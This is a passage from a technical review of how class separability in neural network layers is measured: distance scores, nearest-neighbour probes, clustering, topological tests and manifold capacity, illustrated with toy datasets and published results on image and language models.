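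The rise means the classes became less compact relative to the distances between them. It doesn't show that any boundary between them became more complicated. The rise is also small, since the GDV of the CIFAR-10 photographs was only about −0.03 before the first layer. Part of the rise may not be learned. Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets, with and without a nonlinear step afterwards, and the GDV rose by about 0.01 on average. By contrast, a one-to-one linear map can't change linear separability.

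Compactness can also fall while a network improves. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2024) tracks the radius of each class and the distance between class centres in a two-layer network as it learns to sort digits into two groups. For the first 12 to 15 passes through the data, the classes shrank and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and moved closer again, though not all the way back, while the training error kept falling.

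About 800 of the 8,192 training images caused the reversal. The network still misclassified these images at the turning point, and fitting them made the rest less separated. When Ciceri and colleagues removed them and trained again, the classes kept shrinking, but the error on test images rose much more than when they removed the same number of random images. Stopping training at the best distance score would have been too early.

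### Nearest neighbours

Thornton's separability index is the share of points whose nearest neighbour has the same label. *Measuring group-separability in geometrical space* (2019) gives it as

$$TH=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i,x_i')$$

where $x_i'$ is the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, and $f$ is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. Well-separated classes score 1 and two thoroughly mixed classes of equal size about 0.5. *Measuring group-separability in geometrical space* adds that the index is also near 0.5 when the class centres coincide, but the rings are a counterexample. If the points are close together, every point's nearest neighbour is on its own ring and the index is 1.

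| Score | Best value | Two rings | Four clusters | Overlapping lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDV | −1 | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Silhouette | 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Thornton's index, many points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A nearest-neighbour probe turns the same idea into a classifier. It stores the labelled activation vectors and gives a new one the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours. Thornton's index is the accuracy of this probe with $k=1$, tested on each point in turn. On the overlapping lines, a vote among many neighbours would raise the accuracy from 75% to the best possible 83%, because a single neighbour in the mixed middle often belongs to the minority class. *LeJEPA* (2025), which describes a way to train image networks without labels, instead averages the labels of all stored points within a fixed radius. On densely sampled rings, any radius below 1 works, because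 no point of the other ring is that close.

Researchers who train image networks often report both linear and nearest-neighbour accuracy. In *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026), the new method scored below an established one, SimCLR, on both probes on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. The gap was 1.2 points on the linear probe and 0.4 on the nearest-neighbour probe.

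The soft nearest neighbour loss replaces the fixed number of neighbours with weights that shrink with distance. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, define it for $b$ points as

$$l=-\frac1b\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the chance of drawing a neighbour of the same class when near points are much more likely to be drawn than distant ones. Raising the temperature $T$ makes distant points more likely to be drawn. On the four clusters the loss is 0.04 at a temperature of 1 and 0.50 at 4. At very high temperatures it approaches 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the value for pure guessing, because every point then counts equally. On the rings it is 0.32 at a temperature of 1 and almost 0 at 0.1. Frosst and colleagues avoid having to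 choose a temperature by taking the lowest loss over all temperatures. They note that a class can have a low loss even when it consists of several separate pure clusters, as both classes do in the four-cluster example.

Frosst and colleagues measured the soft nearest neighbour loss in the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The loss dropped sharply in every layer at the start of training, then rose again in all but the last layer, presumably because the earlier layers were learning features that several classes share. They then rewarded networks for keeping the classes mixed in the hidden layers. Average test accuracy rose slightly, from 90.25% to 91.06% on a set of clothing images and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. Well-separated classes in a middle layer are therefore not a reliable sign of a better network.

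### Density, dimension and the choice of distance

Neighbour scores depend on how many points are sampled from the rings, even when the shape of the classes stays the same. Suppose each ring has 12 evenly spaced points, at the same angles on both. Adjacent points on the outer ring are 1.04 apart, but the nearest point on the inner ring is only 1 away. Every outer point's nearest neighbour is therefore in the wrong class, and Thornton's index is 0.5. With 13 points per ring, the spacing on the outer ring falls to 0.96 and the index rises to 1.

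In many dimensions, where spheres replace the rings, the number of points needed becomes impossibly large. The directions from the centre to two random points are almost always close to perpendicular, so two points on the outer sphere are about 2.83 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are only about 2.24 apart. The nearest neighbour of almost every outer point is therefore an inner point, unless the data is dense enough for outer points to have close neighbours on their own sphere. That takes a few hundred points per sphere in ten dimensions and roughly $10^{19}$ in a hundred. A quadratic probe could separate the spheres using only the distance from the centre.

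*On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier goes to zero as the dimension grows if the squared distance between the class means, per dimension, is larger than the difference between the class variances. Concentric spheres do not meet this requirement, because their means coincide and their variances differ.

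The dimension that matters is usually the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary, rather than the length of the activation vector. A ring drawn in a space of 2,048 dimensions still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and its points keep the same neighbours. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Diego Doimo's doctoral thesis (2025), reports that the intrinsic dimension of a layer was typically between 10 and 100 in the image networks he studied. On the spheres, results went from manageable to hopeless over that range.

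High intrinsic dimension also makes all distances similar. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in 300 dimensions where most pairs of points are about 25 apart and none are closer than 20. A little noise can then change which point is nearest. Some points also become hubs, which are the nearest neighbours of many others. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) warns that hubs can make nearest-neighbour analysis meaningless.

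The result also depends on the distance measure. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It therefore puts both rings on the same circle, and Thornton's index drops from 1 to about 0.5, but the four clusters stay apart. With Euclidean distance, a few large coordinates can dominate the result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a handful of dimensions 10 to 100 times larger than the median in every transformer it examined.

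Such dimensions distort cosine distance too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that a single one in Google's Gemma models made the directions for negation in different languages look much more alike than they otherwise would. The GDV's rescaling removes this problem but amplifies noise.

The choice of distance measure can reverse a finding. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) correlates distances between activations with how "evil" a model's answers were. For a Gemma model trained on insecure code, the correlation was positive with Euclidean distance and negative with cosine distance. The Euclidean distance mostly measured the length of the activation vectors, and its correlation with that length was 0.99.

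### Density-based clustering

The scores so far start from the labels. A clustering method groups the points without using the labels, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match the classes. The usual score for this is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often the grouping and the labels agree on whether a pair of points belongs together, corrected for chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

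The best-known method, k-means, assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, so it can't recover the rings. In *Round-Trip KNN Clustering* (2026), it had an ARI of −0.0004 on two circles, even with $k$ set to 2. Density-based methods, which find crowded regions separated by emptier space, recovered the circles.

Density methods can also fail on rings. If two rings have the same number of points but the outer one has twice the circumference, it is half as dense. *The SpectACl of Nonconvex Clustering* (2019) shows that DBSCAN, which joins points in regions above a chosen density, failed to find two noisy circles for this reason.

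A density method also requires each class to be in one piece. In the four-cluster example it finds four groups, and the ARI with the two classes is 0.5, although no group mixes the classes. *DCSI* (Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann, 2023) turns this requirement into a score. The index discards isolated points, then divides the smallest distance between the classes by the largest gap that must be bridged to connect all the points of one class. It converts this ratio $q$ into $q/(1+q)$.

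With 100 evenly spaced points per ring, the gap between the rings is 1 and the largest gap within a ring is 0.13, so the index is 0.89. The four clusters score only 0.41, because the two halves of a class are 2.83 apart while the classes are only 2 apart. Gauss and colleagues computed several scores on simulated data, including the three datasets below. They rescaled the silhouette to run from 0 to 1, and random labels score 0.5.

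| Score | Circles | Classes in three separate pieces | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, rescaled | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| DCSI | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Gauss and colleagues designed DCSI to give a low score to classes in several pieces, because they want to know whether the labels match the natural groups in the data. That low score is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether a network can tell two classes apart.

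### Linear probes and density peaks in image networks

Doimo compared linear probes with density-based clustering at each layer of two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. Doimo used 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. The clustering method estimates the density around each point from the distance to its neighbours, finds the peaks, and merges two peaks when the dip between them is too shallow to be statistically reliable. The method doesn't use the class labels, which Doimo needed only afterwards to compute its ARI.

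In ResNet-152, linear-probe accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily through the network and peaked after layer 151. The ARI stayed near zero for most of the depth, then rose sharply from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.12 at layer 148, 0.4 at layer 151 and about 0.6 at the end. On the simpler task of telling animals from objects in photographs, the probe stopped improving around layer 124, where the ARI also first rose above zero.

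In the transformer, the ARI began to rise several blocks before the probe reached its best accuracy:

| Labels | ARI starts to rise | Linear probe levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Animals or objects | block 7 | block 11 |
| 300 classes | block 13 | block 18 |

The curves diverge because a linear probe can divide a cloud of uniform density, whereas clustering requires a region of low density between the groups. Probe accuracy can therefore rise steadily while the points form a single cloud with no gaps, as happened through most of ResNet-152. After probe accuracy levels off, it also gives little information about the later layers, where the density peaks keep splitting into finer groups.

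This splitting makes the ARI hard to interpret, because the score falls when a class is divided among several clusters, as with the four clusters. In the transformer, the ARI for animals and objects never rose above about 0.11. Yet between blocks 13 and 18, 16% of the photographs lay in more than 150 small clusters that were over 98% pure for animals or objects.

The share of neighbours with the same label doesn't have this problem. It can be high long before the classes form separate groups. In ResNet-152, the share among each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours was 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 at the three layers where the ARI was 0.02, 0.12 and 0.4. In iGPT, a network that learns to generate images without any labels, the ARI for the 300 classes was essentially zero at every layer, but around layer 20, 35% of a photograph's neighbours came from its own class, compared with about 0.3% by chance.

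### Uses on language models

Researchers often add a distance score when a linear probe already has maximum accuracy. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell ordinary text from simple sums, including sums written out in words. Accuracy on held-out texts was 100% at every layer after the embedding step, in which the model looks up a vector for each token. They therefore computed the GDV to see how far apart the two groups were, and found it negative for most pairs of datasets and most layers of Gemma-2-9B. The size of the value is more informative than its sign, since the rings and the overlapping lines also have negative values, which makes a negative sign weak evidence by itself.

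*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) used the GDV to compare BERT's layers on four sentence patterns. The GDV was lowest at layer 4, at about −0.072, and the paper calls this layer the point of optimal linear separability. But the two rings have almost the same GDV, and no hyperplane separates the rings. The result shows that the patterns were slightly more compact at layer 4 than at other layers. To support the claim about linear separability, the study would need a linear probe at each layer.

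Distance scores and probes can give similar results. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the measured separation between true and false answers in Llama-3.1-8B rose through the early blocks and levelled off around block 14, where a neural-network probe had its best AUC of 0.914.

But both methods can pick up the same accidental difference between the classes. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, that difference may have been the question format. The separation ratio was above 1 for every pair of classes, less than 1.5% of the points fell inside another class's convex hull, and a two-dimensional map of the activations showed three clean clusters.

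Neighbour scores have a similar confound, because a token's nearest neighbours in a language model are often the same word in other sentences. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) found that this was true of nearly all nearest neighbours in early and middle layers. The share fell in later layers but stayed far above chance. A nearest-neighbour probe can therefore score well by matching words if each word appears mostly in one class. If words appear equally in both classes, the probe may do badly even when a direction in the layer separates the classes cleanly.

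## What do topology and manifold capacity measure?

Distance and neighbour scores depend on how close the points lie to each other. Topology describes the shape the points form, regardless of distance. Its basic quantities are the Betti numbers. The first counts a shape's connected pieces, the second its loops, and the third its enclosed hollows, such as the inside of a balloon. A circle has one piece and one loop, so its first two Betti numbers are (1, 1). Bending or stretching the circle doesn't change these numbers, but cutting it or filling it in removes the loop.

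| Data in the plane | Betti numbers of each class | Best boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Two rings | (1, 1) | a circle |
| The same two rings side by side | (1, 1) | a straight line |
| Four clusters | (2, 0) | the product of the coordinates |
| Overlapping lines | (1, 0) | none is perfect |

Betti numbers describe each class separately, so they don't measure where two classes lie relative to each other. Two rings have the same Betti numbers whether or not one surrounds the other. The overlapping lines (one class from −1 to 1, the other from −3 to 3) each have the simplest possible Betti numbers, although no boundary of any shape separates them.

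A finite sample is also a set of separate points, so a researcher has to choose a scale before counting pieces or loops. The usual method joins every pair of points closer than the scale and fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined. Suppose 100 points lie evenly on the inner ring, about 0.06 apart. Below that scale, the method finds 100 pieces. From 0.06 to about 1.7 it finds one piece and one loop, and above 1.7 the triangles cover the hole. Persistent homology repeats the count at every scale and treats the features that persist over a long range of scales as real.

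### Betti numbers inside trained networks

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, tracked Betti numbers from layer to layer. They built three datasets with known topology. The first had nine discs of one class in nine holes in a larger disc of the other class. The second had nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and the third had nine sets of nested spheres, with a ball in the middle of each set. They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers, until the networks made no errors on the training points and almost none on new ones.

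The networks nearly always reduced each class to a single piece without holes. ReLU networks did so faster than networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. Shallow networks made most of the changes in their last layers, while deeper ones spread them more evenly across layers.

Naitzat and colleagues attribute the difference between the activation functions to whether they merge points. ReLU sends many inputs to zero, so it can collapse a complicated part of a class into one point. In exact arithmetic, tanh never merges two points, and a layer that keeps all its points distinct can't change the topology, so they suggest that tanh networks change it through rounding errors. A tanh network can also merge points in any layer with fewer units than the one before, such as the last layer of these networks.

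On real data the result depends heavily on the scale. Naitzat and colleagues trained networks with ten layers to tell handwritten zeros from other digits and added up the Betti numbers of the zeros at every layer. They measured distance in steps between neighbouring images:

| Images joined if at most | Input | Layer 5, ReLU | Layer 10, ReLU | Layer 10, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step apart | 525 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
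| 2 steps apart | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 steps apart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The ReLU network seems to simplify an extremely complicated shape at one step, but at three steps the zeros in the input already form one piece without holes, so the network has nothing to simplify.

A shape can also appear to lose a loop that it still has. A layer might squeeze a ring into an ellipse 4 long and 0.01 wide, and a count at a scale of 0.1 would then miss the loop. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiments with smaller samples and found the same fast fall in Betti numbers. When it counted only the changes caused by the network merging points, the topology changed much more gradually, so the early fall was mostly a change of geometry.

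### Why a narrow network can't un-nest the rings

No continuous, invertible map of the plane can make the two rings linearly separable. Such a map turns the outer ring into another closed curve and keeps the inner ring inside it. If that curve lies entirely on one side of a straight line, everything inside it does too, including the inner ring. No straight line can therefore separate the two.

Olah's 2014 essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* applied this to neural networks. A layer with two tanh units and an invertible weight matrix is a map of this kind, and so is any stack of such layers. The essay concludes that a network can't separate a disc from a ring around it unless some layer has at least three units, however deep the network is.

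In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) extended the result to ReLU, which isn't invertible. They used the linking number, which counts how often one closed curve winds through another. It is 1 or −1 for two interlocked circles in three dimensions and 0 for two circles lying apart. The counterpart in the plane is the number of times a curve winds around a point. The outer ring winds once around every point of the inner ring.

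If a hyperplane separates two shapes, their linking number is 0, because each shape can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other. Ren and Lim prove that a network can't bring the number to 0 if its layers are no wider than the input and its activation functions never reverse the order of two numbers:

1. An invertible linear step can only change the sign of the linking number.
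2. ReLU and tanh keep the order of any two numbers, or make them equal. Imagine every point sliding in a straight line from its position before the activation function to its position after it. Two points that differ in some coordinate keep their order there until the end, so they can't collide on the way. The linking number is a whole number that can only change in a collision, so it stays the same.
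3. A linear step that flattens the space makes linked shapes intersect, and later layers can't separate points that have merged.

Adding a third unit makes the rings linearly separable. If the three ReLU units have directions 120° apart, their outputs sum to at most 1 on the inner ring and at least 1.73 on the outer one, so a threshold between those values separates the rings.

Folding can also separate the rings, without added width. The function $|x|$ reverses the order of negative numbers. Applied to both coordinates, it folds the rings into two quarter circles, which a line can separate. A ReLU network can fold if it has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, because $|x|=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. GELU, a common activation function in language models, dips slightly before it rises, so it can fold without skip connections.

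A linking number of 0 isn't enough for linear separability. If the two rings lie flat in three-dimensional space, with every third coordinate equal to 0, their linking number is 0 because one ring can be lifted away from the other without touching it. But the disc inside the outer ring still contains the inner one, so no plane separates them until a layer uses the third dimension. No line separates the classes in the four clusters either, although there is no topological obstacle even in the plane, since a continuous map can slide the clusters past each other.

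Ren and Lim tested the theorem on two thickened, interlocked rings in three dimensions, using networks three units wide and 30 training runs per depth. No ReLU network without skip connections exceeded 92.8% accuracy. With skip connections, the best run was perfect at every depth from three to eight layers, and the average was at least 96.6%. The theorem rules out only perfect accuracy, so a network can still score above 90% if it misclassifies only a small region where the rings interlock.

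The theorem matters much less in wide layers. Two shapes can link only if their dimensions add up to one less than the dimension of the space. The intrinsic dimensions that Doimo measured, typically 100 at most, are far too small for two classes to link in 2,048 dimensions.

Ren and Lim projected the CIFAR-10 photographs onto three dimensions and looked for links between the classes. They found that 27 of the 45 pairs of classes were linked in more than 70% of their runs. Classifiers tended to confuse a pair more often when it was linked in more runs (r ≈ 0.48). Ren and Lim present this as suggestive. They found the links in the projection, and the original images, which have 3,072 values each, may have none.

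### An overlap test with shuffled labels

Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, applies topology to two classes together. The test takes 200 activation vectors per class, projects them onto five dimensions, and places a ball of radius $r$ around every point. It then looks at the region that the balls of both classes cover and computes its Euler characteristic, which in two or three dimensions is

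$$\chi=\text{pieces}-\text{loops}+\text{hollows}$$

An empty region has a $\chi$ of 0. The test adds up the absolute value of $\chi$ over a range of radii, from 0 to half the median distance between points, then repeats the calculation 199 times with shuffled labels. The interaction quotient is the real total divided by the average total from the shuffled labels. A quotient near 1 means the classes overlap as much as two random groups would, and a quotient near 0 means they are apart. If the real total is lower than all 199 shuffled totals, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

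The range of radii for the four clusters ends at about 1, where the balls of the two classes first meet. The quotient is therefore close to 0, which is correct because the classes don't overlap. A linear probe still scores 50% on them because it measures something other than overlap.

The two rings show that the Euler characteristic $\chi$ of the overlap can be zero even when the thickened classes overlap. The thickened rings meet at $r=0.5$, and from there up to $r=2$ their overlap is an annulus between radius $2-r$ and radius $1+r$. An annulus has one piece and one loop, so $\chi=1-1=0$, the same as for no overlap. In Majhi's own example, two concentric rings are so close that they meet at $r=0.04$, yet the unprotected test classifies them as separated with a p-value of 0.005.

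To guard against this, Majhi uses the radius at which the two classes first meet, which is half the smallest distance between them. If $\chi$ stays at 0 just beyond that radius, the test is inconclusive, and the researcher has to compute the Betti numbers of the overlap. This happens with concentric rings, where the guard prevents a false result.

The guard never triggered in 52,650 measurements across 111 trained networks. This is evidence that class clouds rarely meet in a ring-shaped band, at least in five-dimensional projections of image networks. It doesn't rule out concentric spheres, because a thick spherical shell in five dimensions has a $\chi$ of 2, so the overlap of two such spheres wouldn't trigger the guard.

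The networks separated their classes mainly in their deepest layers and early in training. In a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average quotient fell from 0.72 after the first layer to 0.63, 0.57 and 0.18 after the next three stages. In a 20-layer version, the quotient fell over training from 0.78 to 0.16 in the last stage, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 in the first layer.

Another network, which had memorised random labels, serves as a control. Its quotients were about 1 in every stage except the last, where they averaged 0.26. A low quotient in the last stage therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about real classes.

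Majhi first compared training checkpoints using the raw total, before dividing by the shuffled average. Of 12,375 comparisons, 5,633 were statistically significant, and every significant change during the first pass through the data went the wrong way, towards more overlap. The activations were spreading out then, and the total grows with their size. After rescaling, 2,707 changes were significant, and 2,026 of them were decreases. A measure that depends on activation size can therefore produce highly significant results unrelated to separation.

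Scores that take less compute do as well for some purposes. On the raw pixels of handwritten digits, the quotient ranked the 45 pairs of digits in a similar order to how often a classifier confused them (a rank correlation of 0.83). The error of a linear probe did equally well, at 0.83, and the share of each image's five nearest neighbours that came from the other class did slightly better, at 0.86.

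The quotient is also a weak predictor of test accuracy. Majhi fitted regressions to 96 networks that differed in depth, width and training method, and tested each prediction on a network left out of the fit:

| Scores used for the prediction | Share of the variation in test accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| Interaction quotients | 34% |
| Total mixup, an older topological overlap score | 84% |
| Raw overlap totals and first-contact radii | 94% |
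| Standard scores, mainly linear-probe accuracy | 99% |
| Standard scores plus the raw overlap scores | 99% |

No topological score did better than the linear probe. The comparison favours the probe, because a probe's accuracy just before a network's last layer is almost the same quantity as test accuracy.

Accuracy and separation also don't always improve together. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images lowered the last-stage quotient for 44 of the 45 class pairs and raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy by 3.3 points but also raised the quotient for 32 pairs. Majhi concludes that the test is valuable because it gives p-values and handles three or more classes at once, which the scores that take less compute don't do.

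### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity is a measure of linear separability for many classes at once. In this field, a manifold is the cloud of activation vectors that belong to one class, such as all pictures of dogs. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) defines the capacity as

$$\alpha=\frac PN$$

where $N$ is the number of dimensions and $P$ is the largest number of classes for which a hyperplane can still split most random two-way groupings. Every member of a class gets the same label, so a grouping might put dogs and lorries on one side and cats and ships on the other.

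Cover's theorem implies that the capacity is 2 if each class is a single random point. Larger clouds are harder to keep on one side of a hyperplane, so their capacity is lower. If each class has $M$ points with no more in common than points of different classes, the hyperplane has to place $PM$ unrelated points, and the capacity is $2/M$, or 0.04 for 50 images per class. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* also links higher capacity to clouds with a smaller radius, fewer dimensions and less correlated centres.

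A simulation can estimate the capacity of a real layer. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes one that projects the clouds onto random subspaces to find the smallest number of dimensions in which a hyperplane can still separate them. The estimated capacity is the number of classes divided by this number of dimensions.

Uri Cohen and colleagues published the best-known application of manifold capacity to image networks in 2020. According to Majhi's summary, the class clouds shrank and became less correlated from layer to layer, which raised the capacity. Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024) add in *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* that the capacity Cohen and colleagues measured stayed close to its lower bound in the early layers, so it gave little information about what those layers do.

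The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes manifold capacity as the largest number of classes that a linear readout can distinguish. Because it depends on a linear readout, manifold capacity has the same limit as $LS_*$ and D-LSM.

The formula that Chun and colleagues used for two classes shows this on the standard examples. It multiplies every activation vector of one class by −1 and takes the cone of all nonnegative weighted sums of the vectors from both classes. It then draws a random vector $t$ from a standard normal distribution and finds the point of the cone closest to $t$. The squared length of that point, averaged over draws of $t$, is $N^*$, the number of random dimensions needed to separate the classes. The capacity is $2/N^*$.

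On the two rings, the flipped and unflipped points surround the origin, so the cone is the whole plane. The closest point in the cone to $t$ is therefore $t$ itself, and its squared length averages 2. The same holds for the four clusters.

| Two classes | $N^*$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Single points in perpendicular directions | 1 | 2 |
| Rings of radius 1 centred at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) | 0.63 | 3.2 |
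| Two rings | 2 | 1 |
| Four clusters | 2 | 1 |
| Overlapping lines | 1 | 2 |

The overlapping lines score twice as high as the two rings, although only the rings are separable. When no hyperplane through the origin separates the classes, $N^*$ is the number of dimensions that the data span, and the lines span only one. This problem rarely arises in a language model, whose activation vectors usually have enough dimensions for some hyperplane to separate the classes, but it could arise in a low-dimensional projection.

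### Capacity with a nonlinear readout

Mignacco and colleagues extended manifold capacity to curved boundaries made of flat pieces. They cut the activation space with $K$ hyperplanes into up to $2^K$ regions, which they call contexts, and let each region have its own linear classifier:

$$f(x)=\sum_{c} g_c(x)\;w_c\cdot x$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in region $c$ and 0 otherwise. The context-dependent capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension that this combined rule can split. With no cuts, it equals the ordinary capacity.

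One cut is enough for the four clusters. The line $x_1=0$ leaves one cluster of each class on either side, where the sign of $x_2$ separates them. No number of cuts through the origin is enough for the two rings, because doubling $x$ keeps it in the same region and only doubles $f(x)$. A point on the inner ring therefore always gets the same label as the point twice as far out in the same direction. If each classifier has an offset, two perpendicular cuts are enough, because a straight line separates the rings within each quarter of the plane.

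Extra regions also raise capacity for data with no structure. For random single points, capacity can reach $2^{K+1}$, so each cut can double it. A rise in capacity with more cuts is therefore weak evidence about a layer. Comparing layers with the same number of cuts is more useful.

Mignacco and colleagues made this comparison on ResNet-50, using 50 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. The ordinary capacity stayed almost flat until the last layers. A single random cut made changes in the early layers visible, and more cuts made them clearer. In a network trained to classify images, the capacity dropped from the input to the first hidden layer and then rose steadily. In a network trained without labels using SimCLR, it rose in the earlier layers and fell towards the output.

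The number of regions needed to reach a given capacity also measures how complicated the boundary between classes is. In the network trained with labels, the last layer reached a capacity of 0.1 without any cut, while the first hidden layer needed 16 regions. An ordinary linear probe can miss this kind of change, which quantifies the idea that a network gradually straightens class boundaries.

Capacity also depends on the choice of cuts. When Mignacco and colleagues cut along the directions in which the activations varied most, leaving out the first, capacity was higher than with random cuts in every case, and its pattern across layers was significantly different. A researcher who tries many cuts and keeps the best ones has the same problem as one who uses a flexible probe, because part of the result comes from the search.

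### Capacity during reasoning

Chun and colleagues used ordinary linear capacity to track intermediate results during written reasoning. Each of their 256 true/false expressions had 31 steps. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, got the final answer right on 99.2% of the expressions when it wrote out its steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately. At fixed points in the written reasoning, they grouped the activation vectors by the correct result of a given step and measured how separable the two groups were.

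The capacity for a step peaked just before the model wrote that step's result, then dropped close to the level of random labels. A linear probe on the same activations stayed above 90% accurate through the next two steps. The two measures can disagree because a probe needs only one direction that separates the groups, even by a small gap. Capacity depends on whether the groups remain separable when the activations are projected onto a few random dimensions, where wide variation in other directions can hide the gap.

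The second rise came at the later step that needed the result, and might have happened only because the model was about to write that result again. Chun and colleagues therefore made the model write asterisks in place of the line that restated earlier results, and the rise remained. The capacity of an earlier result also correlated with how much attention the model gave it while working on the step that used it (r = 0.72).

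The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b got only 78% of the final answers right. It also appeared when Ministral read a short description of a person and decided whether they met a set of conditions, such as a minimum age and income. Ministral got all 256 cases right in a fixed format and 83% in free prose, and the rises in capacity occurred in both.

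Chun and colleagues interpret the fall after each step as the model clearing space for the next one. A linear measure can't establish this, because a result could remain in the middle layers in a form that a nonlinear block can use. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the model relies mainly on linear separability for its intermediate steps, and that the measure may miss nonlinear computation.
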